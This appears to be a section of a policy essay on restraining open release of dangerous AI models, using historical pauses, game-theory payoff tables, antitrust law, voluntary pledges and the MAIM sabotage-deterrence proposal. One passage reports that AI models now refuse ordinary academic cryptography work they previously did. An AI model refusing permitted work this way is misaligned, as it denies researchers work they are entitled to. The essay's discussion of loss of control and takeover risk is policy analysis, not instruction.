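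Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts delays in disclosure but not in research (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She wants AI companies, security agencies and academics to coordinate, and agrees that defenders sometimes need time before details become public. But she argues that people trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field.

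The companies' account supports her doubt about containment. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third could too. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic reportedly paused in October, so if that gap held for cryptography, a Chinese developer could reach the same point in January. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer.

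Limits on research can also harm people who have nothing to do with the secret. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that AI models now refuse to help academic cryptographers with ordinary work that the same models would have done a few weeks earlier. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but thinks such limits could let the NSA stifle independent research, as it has tried to do at various times over the past half-century. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own reasons to want to learn of weaknesses before others do, and perhaps to delay discussing them.

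### When restraint held, and what that means for AGI

The table compares the cases with a ban on publishing an AGI's weights. "Violation" means the act that the restriction was supposed to prevent.

| Case | Who could break it | Commercial stakes | Ease of copying | Visibility of a violation | Trust between rivals | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | A few states | Low | Hard without uranium and large plants | High for mines and plants, low for spying | Very low | Never began |
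| Recombinant DNA | Dozens of laboratories | Low, then rising | Easy for trained biologists | High if they published | High | 7 months, then guidelines |
| Encryption exports | Thousands of programmers and companies | High | Very easy | High for products, low for private copies | Low between government and industry | Partly, until 2000 |
| Bird flu | A few laboratories | Low | Hard without a secure laboratory | High if they published | Fairly high | About 6 months for the papers, a year for the experiments |
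| Encryption weaknesses | At least three American companies, perhaps foreign ones | High | Easy once written down | Low | Some among American companies, little with China | Some months so far |
| Publishing an AGI | A few developers at first | Very high | Very easy after release | High, but too late to reverse | Low | |

A pause is easier to maintain when few actors can break it, but that was not the main reason biologists complied in 1974. Suppose 100 laboratories can each break a pause and decide independently. For an even chance that all of them comply, each must be 99.3% likely to do so (0.993^100 ≈ 0.5). With five developers, each need be only 87% likely. The biologists probably reached the higher level of compliance because breaking the pause offered so little reward. An experiment would help a biologist's career only if it was published, and publishing it would have exposed the violation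 to the journals and funders whose approval the biologist needed.

An AI developer can publish a model without a journal's permission and is rewarded for doing so, so only an outside penalty could deter it. A government would at least know whom to punish, since a company that wants credit for its model has to put its name on it. But a biologist who broke the pause usually risked one accident in one laboratory, while a developer who published a dangerous AGI would have distributed it to everyone before anybody noticed.

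In both biological cases, biologists also paused for a definite purpose, to write safety rules or to hear objections, and they expected to resume their work soon. A permanent ban on open release would restrict developers much more. A ban that lasted until defenders had finished a stated task, such as replacing vulnerable encryption, would be closer to the restraint people have accepted before.

The events of 2026 show that companies with a great deal of money at stake can withhold dangerous knowledge when they would gain little by publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models, and keeping an attack secret did not require them to withdraw a product. They also depend on the same encryption as everyone else. A closed developer could likewise keep an AGI's weights private, since it would still earn money from its customers.

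A company that competes by publishing its models would give up far more. If Moonshot accepted a ban on open release, it would lose its main way of attracting foreign users while Anthropic and OpenAI carried on selling access. The Soviet Union objected to much the same arrangement in 1946, when Baruch asked it to accept controls before the United States gave up its bombs.

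## Could rival companies and states agree?

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly every developer that can build a leading model today. But each government would gain by breaking the agreement if the other kept it.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to let their companies publish a dangerous model. If both restrict open release, each gets 3 points. If only one publishes, it gets 4 because its technology spreads around the world. The other state loses users and faces new attacks, so it gets 0. If both publish, neither gains an edge and both face the attacks, so each gets 1.

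| | State B restricts | State B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restricts** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **State A publishes** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

State A does better by publishing whatever State B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if State B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if State B publishes. The same is true for State B, so both publish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Competing companies face a similar dilemma, but a government can punish them, while no one has authority over two great powers.

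Now suppose the states sign an agreement, each detects a breach by the other with probability p, and a detected breach lowers the violator's payoff by 4. A state that publishes while the other complies gets 4 − 4p on average. This is less than the 3 it would get by complying if p is above one quarter.

Even with good detection, an agreement can fail, because only the other state can punish a breach, and it can hardly do so while committing one itself. A state that expects the other to cheat will therefore still publish, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. It is now stable for both states to keep the agreement and also for both to break it, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

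The example also shows how much the states need to trust each other. If p is the probability of detection and q is the probability that the other state will comply, restricting is worth 3q and publishing is worth q(4 − 4p) + (1 − q). Restricting is better when p × q is more than one quarter. If detection is certain, q needs to be only slightly above 25%. If the chance of detection is 50%, q must be above 50%, and if it is 30%, q must be above about 83%. Better monitoring can therefore replace some trust, but if p is below one quarter, even complete trust is not enough.

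### What each state would have to check

An open release is easy to detect, because the company wants people to find and download the model. A government could try to hide its role in a release by arranging a leak and blaming thieves. To prevent this, the agreement could count any leak or theft of a dangerous model's weights as a breach by the state where the developer is based. This would also give each government a reason to improve its companies' security.

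The states would have to agree beforehand on which models are too dangerous to publish. Otherwise the publisher's government could deny that the model was one of them. The states would need common tests and testers whom both sides trusted. Even then, as with a domestic ban, the penalty could deter a release but not reverse it.

Secret training is much harder to detect. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to count chips and examine records of their use, and each government would worry that the inspectors were spies.

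A ban on publication needs none of these inspections, so it is easier to verify than a limit on development. But it would not address Amodei's main fear, that an authoritarian state will secretly train a powerful model for its army. It could also increase suspicion, since each side might think the other was keeping its models closed to hide its lead.

### What the follower would want in return

Unlike the two states in the table, the United States and China have different interests. American companies earn most by selling access to closed models, while Chinese companies win foreign users by publishing weights. Suppose a mutual ban gives the leading state 5 and the follower 1, while unrestricted publication gives the leader 1 and the follower 2. The follower would refuse to sign the ban, however good the monitoring was.

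The ban still produces more in total, 6 instead of 3, so the leader can compensate the follower. A transfer of more than 1 and less than 4 leaves both better off than they would be under unrestricted publication. If the leader transfers 2, each ends up with 3.

The leader could offer the follower guaranteed access to its closed models in return for not publishing banned ones, and withdraw that access as a penalty if the follower published one anyway. If the leader broke its promise, the follower could start publishing again, but after some years of relying on American models, its own developers might no longer build models worth publishing.

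The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ended up cutting off customers everywhere, would make such a promise hard to believe. A Chinese negotiator would want a guarantee that a later president couldn't simply cancel by letter. The United States could, for example, place a working copy of each model in a neutral country, whose government would keep the service running if Washington tried to stop it, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

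China might value advanced chips more than access to models. However, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He has argued that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Beijing could see a limit on open release, combined with those controls, as an agreement to stay behind. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing about an Anthropic initiative, considered both countries' participation essential, but also described the company's safety message as a way to strengthen its market position.

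### What smaller countries would accept

Most countries have no frontier developer, so under a ban they would lose free models and have no closed models of their own to sell. Their main benefit would be greater safety. The two large powers would still need their cooperation, because a developer could move to a country outside the agreement and publish from there.

A threshold that left weaker models open would remove much of the objection. A school or clinic can do most of its work with a model well below the frontier, and Switzerland's Apertus would fall below any plausible threshold. France might be harder to persuade because Mistral competes by publishing its models' weights and hopes to catch up with the leaders.

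Smaller countries would want access to the strongest models without depending on the goodwill of one government. A right to buy from both American and Chinese suppliers would help. So would a reserved share of computing power, because permission to use an AGI is of little use if richer customers have taken all the capacity. Smaller countries could also ask for early warning of software flaws, a share of any vaccines and a vote on where to set the threshold. A country with badly protected hospitals might accept less access in return for more of this help.

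The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a similar exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country joined, although many complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. An unequal agreement can therefore attract countries that see little prospect of building the technology themselves, but those that most want it may refuse to join.

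### What companies have asked governments to do

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They expected AI to do more and more of the research that improves AI, and feared that progress would outrun oversight. They said that both companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). By early August, the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

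The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for a slowdown yet. Their request concerns the pace of development and does not address whether release should be open or closed.

The pace of AI development and the open release of models affect each other. If open models are six months behind and only the closed developers pause for two months, the lag shrinks to about four months. Society would have more time before the next closed model, but defenders would have less time after a closed model's release before an open equivalent arrives. An agreement on pace therefore has to include the developers who publish weights.

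Sam Altman also began to talk about pacing that summer. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause its own training, and he said the company might have to slow down to let society prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for developers to improve their models more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

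According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), David Sacks asked why companies needed the government's approval to slow down. Karpf, a critic of the industry, raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. He doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself.

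Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of progress. He rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

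That power would cover open release, because a government that can block any release can block the publication of weights. But the essay is mainly about testing and pace.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Rival laboratories were more receptive than Terry (2026) suggests in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, which describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also appealed for strict limits, on a single day around the start of December. The main resistance came from the government, which did not want to impose such limits.

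### What companies may agree among themselves

Sacks is right that any company can slow down alone without permission, but an agreement with its rivals to do so could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the deal without weighing the two. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that an agreement to stop developing and releasing models has the form of such a deal.

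He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers look for dangerous capabilities in each new model. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They resume when they have found a way to reduce the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Practical weakness |
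|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | Low | Rivals may carry on |
| Each signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate | One company's failed test still restricts another's output, so a court could treat the contracts as a joint restraint |
| The companies sign a formal agreement to pause | High | A court could condemn it without considering safety |

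Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties would make a pause work, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Arguing that competition is dangerous might not work as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an argument about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

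A private agreement against open release would probably look worse to a court than a general pause. In a pause, every company gives up new products, but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google persuaded their competitors not to publish weights, they would remove the free alternative to what they sell. The payment in the earlier two-company example, in which the leader gives the follower 3 to stay closed, is the kind of bargain antitrust law exists to prevent, and customers would pay for it regardless of its effect on safety.

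Companies can cooperate in other ways that carry less antitrust risk. They can generally share methods for testing models, as long as they don't use the exchange to coordinate prices or launch dates. They can also lobby together for a law. The Supreme Court has protected such lobbying since 1961, even when the law would hurt the companies' competitors, which helps explain why the laboratories took their requests to Washington. Felstead notes that if Congress required every developer to stop at a certain level of danger, obeying would not be a conspiracy. He also wants the antitrust agencies to say which safety agreements they would tolerate, but he opposes a general exemption because companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

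### When voluntary pledges hold

In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow. In terms of the two-state example, both p and q were close to zero.

A pledge at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 came closer to covering release. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise applies to both open and closed models. But each company sets its own thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to prove that one had broken the promise.

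The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September 2026, is weaker. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, along with OpenAI's president. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". The signatories recommend internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, describes no recommendation about open or closed release. She adds that the companies had already adopted several of the recommendations, which makes the promise easy to keep but limits what it achieves.

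Amodei believes competition can spread good practices without an agreement. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety policies, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually become more interested in the policy after a few such messages. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and it has since begun working with some. The White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

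This may work for practices that require a company to give up little compared with the talent or customers it gains. Moonshot or DeepSeek would lose far more by abandoning open release. Publishing also helps a company recruit, so pressure from recruits could push it towards openness as easily as towards caution.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match closely except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Neither government has explained what kind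 of incident would justify an alert (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 17 November, they had not said who would staff the channel (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. The announced terms do not limit open release.

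The talks could still prepare for such a limit. Two governments that used the same tests would find it easier to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish. If someone stole a dangerous model's weights, either government could also use the channel to warn the other before the weights appeared online.

In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, "which means even the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] would need to be on board". He thought limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons might be possible because it would be in China's interest too.

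The two-state example supports his choice of biology. Suppose a model could help someone start a pandemic, and publishing it anywhere lowers each state's payoff by a further 2. A state that publishes alone now gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets if both restrict. It no longer gains by cheating on a partner that complies, even without a penalty. Trust still matters, because if the other state publishes anyway, publishing too brings −1 and holding back brings −2. But restricting is the better choice for each state as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to comply. Hacking is a harder subject to agree on, since each government also wants ways into the other's computers.

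Sacks, by contrast, argued in August that a regulatory agency for AI would handicap the United States against China, which he said "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). Amodei himself had written earlier that if companies in democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian countries would keep going. China has adopted some constraints, but its draft export rules would license open-source releases automatically. The better evidence so far suggests that Beijing will discuss tests and accidents but has not offered to restrict open weights in exchange for anything.

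### Proposals for a wider agreement

China has proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025, and the city would probably host the headquarters. An action plan China published at the same time supports cross-border open-source communities. If the organisation became a forum for release policy, it would start with a preference for openness, which could appeal to countries without frontier developers.

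On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always remain in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could come before an open release, but Burnham's outline sets no rule on publishing model weights.

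The United Nations gives smaller countries the widest representation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose listed topics include open AI models. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy, and neither body covers military uses.

| Initiative | Main subject | Treatment of open release |
|---|---|---|
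| "Pacing the Frontier" | Pace of automated AI research | None |
| Amodei's November proposals | Testing and pace | The government could block any release |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls and audits | None among the reported recommendations |
| US–China dialogue | Testing, incidents and human control | Testing before release, with no limit on it |
| China's proposed organisation | Cooperation and sharing | Supports openness |
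| Manchester Compact | Human control, disclosure and checks | None in the outline |
| UN panel and dialogue | Evidence and discussion | A topic for discussion |

Only Amodei's proposals would let anyone stop a release, but they are one executive's suggestions for American law. The other proposals could produce the shared tests, definitions and contacts that a later agreement on open release would need.

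### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect little from voluntary pauses. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Their paper is about superintelligence, which goes beyond AGI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

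A state that controlled such a system might dominate all others, and one that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rival states would therefore have reason to stop the project. They could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb the building. If each state expects this response, none tries to dominate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and say it already describes the position of the leading powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

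The plan would also limit proliferation, because threatening data centres does not deter terrorists who have none. Governments would track advanced chips, protect the weights of the strongest models from theft, and encourage companies to detect malicious users. Rival states could do this without trusting each other much, since none wants terrorists to have such a model. But protecting weights from theft achieves little if another company gives equivalent weights away, so China would still need to restrain its open-weight developers.

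Sabotage is a poor way to enforce that restraint. A state that publishes a model gives up any monopoly on it, so it is not making the bid for dominance that MAIM is meant to deter. A rival would also have to act in the short time between the end of training and publication, because destroying a data centre after that would leave copies elsewhere. The threat of sabotage could even encourage open release, since a government that feared an attack might publish its best model to ensure it survived, or to convince rivals that it was not seeking control.

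Critics also doubt that the threat would work against secret projects. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that, under MAIM, spies who watch chips and data centres could miss an advance that came from better algorithms, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and provoke a needless attack. The forecaster Peter Wildeford questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons because a nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, on uncertain evidence, and may only delay the project.

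The spying that MAIM requires is also dangerous because an agent who can observe a training run may be able to steal the weights. Countries that can neither sabotage a project nor build one would have no say in when the great powers used force, even though an attack could interrupt services that their hospitals and businesses rely on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposals for tracking chips and opening data centres to view would also be useful to a treaty, because they would raise the chance of detecting a secret project. Two governments that could see each other's projects would have less need to threaten them.
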